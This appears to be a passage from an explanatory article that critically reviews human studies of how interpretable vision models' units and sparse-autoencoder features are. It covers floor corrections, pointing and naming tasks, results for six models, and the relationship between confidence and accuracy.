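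In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses when each score is measured from its own floor, since ResNet-50 is then 23.0 points above its floor and ViT-B/32 is 26.4 points above. But there are other ways to correct for a floor, and they give different answers:

| Comparison | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 80% |
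| Points above the floor | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Accuracy divided by the floor | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Share of the room above the floor | 57.5% | 56.9% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also measures an explanation's usefulness by subtraction. The husky and leaf experiments used division. The last row accounts for how many points each model could gain above its floor, which was 40 for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32.

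A simple model of the participants gives this last measure a meaning. Suppose they understand the unit in a share *k* of the trials and always get those right. In the other trials they rely on elimination and are right as often as in the control experiment, *f*. Their accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) *f*, which gives *k* = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For ResNet-50, *k* is (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 57.5%. For ViT-B/32, it is (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or 56.9%. Under this model, people understood the two networks almost equally well.

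The data are too imprecise to rank the two networks. Given the uncertainty in the two floors alone, both values of *k* could be anywhere from about 55% to 59%. The original gap of 3 points was also well below the 10 points that Zimmermann and colleagues considered important. The control experiment therefore shows that the raw scores are not comparable, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

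Removing the whole floor is also debatable. The control participants still saw nine images that leave the unit inactive, and knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is a small part of understanding it. Some of the 10 points above chance for ResNet-50 may reflect this knowledge. But someone who learns that a unit doesn't respond to corn, for example, still knows almost nothing about what it does respond to.

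Automating the task does not remove the problem. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced participants with a program that compares images. If A is the correct photograph and B the wrong one, the program's preference for A depends on

[*s*(A, strong) − *s*(A, weak)] − [*s*(B, strong) − *s*(B, weak)]

where *s* is a photograph's average similarity to the strongly or weakly activating reference images. Suppose the strong images are uninformative, so that A and B resemble them equally. What remains is *s*(B, weak) − *s*(A, weak), which is positive whenever B looks more like the weak images. The program can therefore also succeed by elimination. Its average scores for the models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores, but this is no reassurance if both have the same inflated floor.

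### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the recognition task with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of individual units, because a unit often responds to several unrelated things. They used the same 559 photographs for all six models and, for each photograph, chose the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

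Participants saw a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs. In the pointing task, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the naming task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

To score a click, the researchers compare it with a heatmap of the new photograph from RISE. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

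- 0.5 × *p* / *m*, if *p* is below *m*
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), otherwise

Suppose the mean value is at percentile 0.70 and someone clicks on a pixel at percentile 0.91. The click is 0.21 above the mean, out of a possible 0.30, so its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.85. Clicking on a pixel with the mean value would score 0.5, and clicking on the one with the highest value would score 1.

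Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but random clicks in this example would average 0.40. About 70% of them would land below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would score 0.75 on average. The overall average would be even lower for a feature confined to a small area, where a few very high values pull the mean further above most pixel values.

People who know nothing about a feature are also unlikely to click at random. Many would click on the main object, and the features in this study may often be on that object because they were chosen for their importance to the prediction. The instructions included a warning that a feature is not necessarily about the main object, but no group clicked without seeing an explanation. The score people would get on the pointing task without one is therefore unknown, and it could differ between models, as it did for the recognition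 task.

Scoring the names is harder because nobody knows the correct name of a feature. The researchers used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to measure how well each description fits the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19, and scores ranged up to 0.35. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

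### Results for six models

ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained on large collections for general use, and are about the size of ViT-B. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The table shows median scores for the two tasks, along with confidence. The second column of scores compares the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, HSIC.

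| Model | Pointing (RISE) | Pointing (HSIC) | Fit of names | Agreement on names | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

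Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. ViT-B beats all four foundation models on every measure except confidence, but the size of its lead depends on the heatmaps. It leads the best foundation model by 0.063 with RISE and by only 0.014 with HSIC. Every score is lower with HSIC, and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth. ViT-B is also the only supervised model of its size in the study, so its lead may not be due to how it was trained.

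How well the names fit also depends on the judge. CLIP is both the judge and one of the six models, so it might favour its own features. With BLIP as the judge, CLIP fell from third place to fifth. SigLIP came last with every judge.

Pointing and naming gave similar rankings of the models, with correlations of about 0.8 between the three measures. Computed metrics may be a poor substitute for such tasks. SigLIP's autoencoder reproduced the model's activity best of the six, but people found its features among the hardest to locate and name. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) applied automated interpretability to features of image models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, and found that standard metrics for autoencoders correlated neither with the resulting scores nor with each other.

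Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to locate and name in models whose features were active in small areas. The correlations were 0.82 to 0.99, although the measure of area and the pointing scores came from the same heatmaps. They also conclude that more capable models are not harder to understand, because none of the correlations with performance was significant. But with only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 in size to be significant. The correlations with accuracy at outlining objects were −0.54 to −0.77, so the study can't rule out a trade-off between performance and interpretability. Among the 835 models tested with the automated recognition task, more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

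### Confidence and accuracy

DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings of the six models, but it came last in pointing and in agreement on names, and second to last in how well the names fitted. Asking people only whether they understood its features would have given a misleadingly good impression. The gap in confidence was small, however, at 3.68 for DINOv2 and 3.61 for ViT-B.

Confidence can still be informative about single answers. For almost all models, participants in the recognition task with natural images were right more often when they were very confident than when they were unsure. With synthetic images, this held for at most two models. Confidence may therefore help identify the better answers within a study but be a poor way to compare models.

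People may also revise their view of how well they understand when they see their results. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues rated their understanding of the explanation method at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after finishing the task, and 3.5 after learning their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

### What score would be high enough

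None of these studies set a score in advance that would count as understanding. Zimmermann and colleagues came closest with their 10-point standard, but it applied to differences between models.

One way to set a standard is to translate the score into what people can do. If the mean of a heatmap is at percentile 0.70, ViT-B's median pointing score of 0.86 corresponds to a click within the strongest 8% of the image, and SigLIP's 0.71 to a click within the strongest 17%. Either score might be enough to tell whether a model uses the wolf or the snow, but perhaps not whether it uses a fox's ear or its snout. Both scores are medians, so half of the clicks were less accurate.

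The difficulty of the questions also has to match the intended use. A high score on the easy version of the recognition task could be enough for an auditor who only needs to recognise a feature when it is extremely active, but one who needs to know whether the feature affected an ordinary decision would need a high score on the harder versions, where participants did much worse.

The standard for predicting a model's output also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the bank's model is right 90% of the time, and a loan officer correctly predicts its output in 95% of the cases where it is right and 55% of those where it is wrong. In daily work, the officer predicts 91% of the outputs (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55%), which meets the bank's requirement of 85%. On a test where the model is wrong half the time, the same officer scores 75% and fails. The 91% is the relevant figure if the bank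 wants officers to anticipate the model's usual decisions, and the 55% is relevant if it wants them to catch mistakes.
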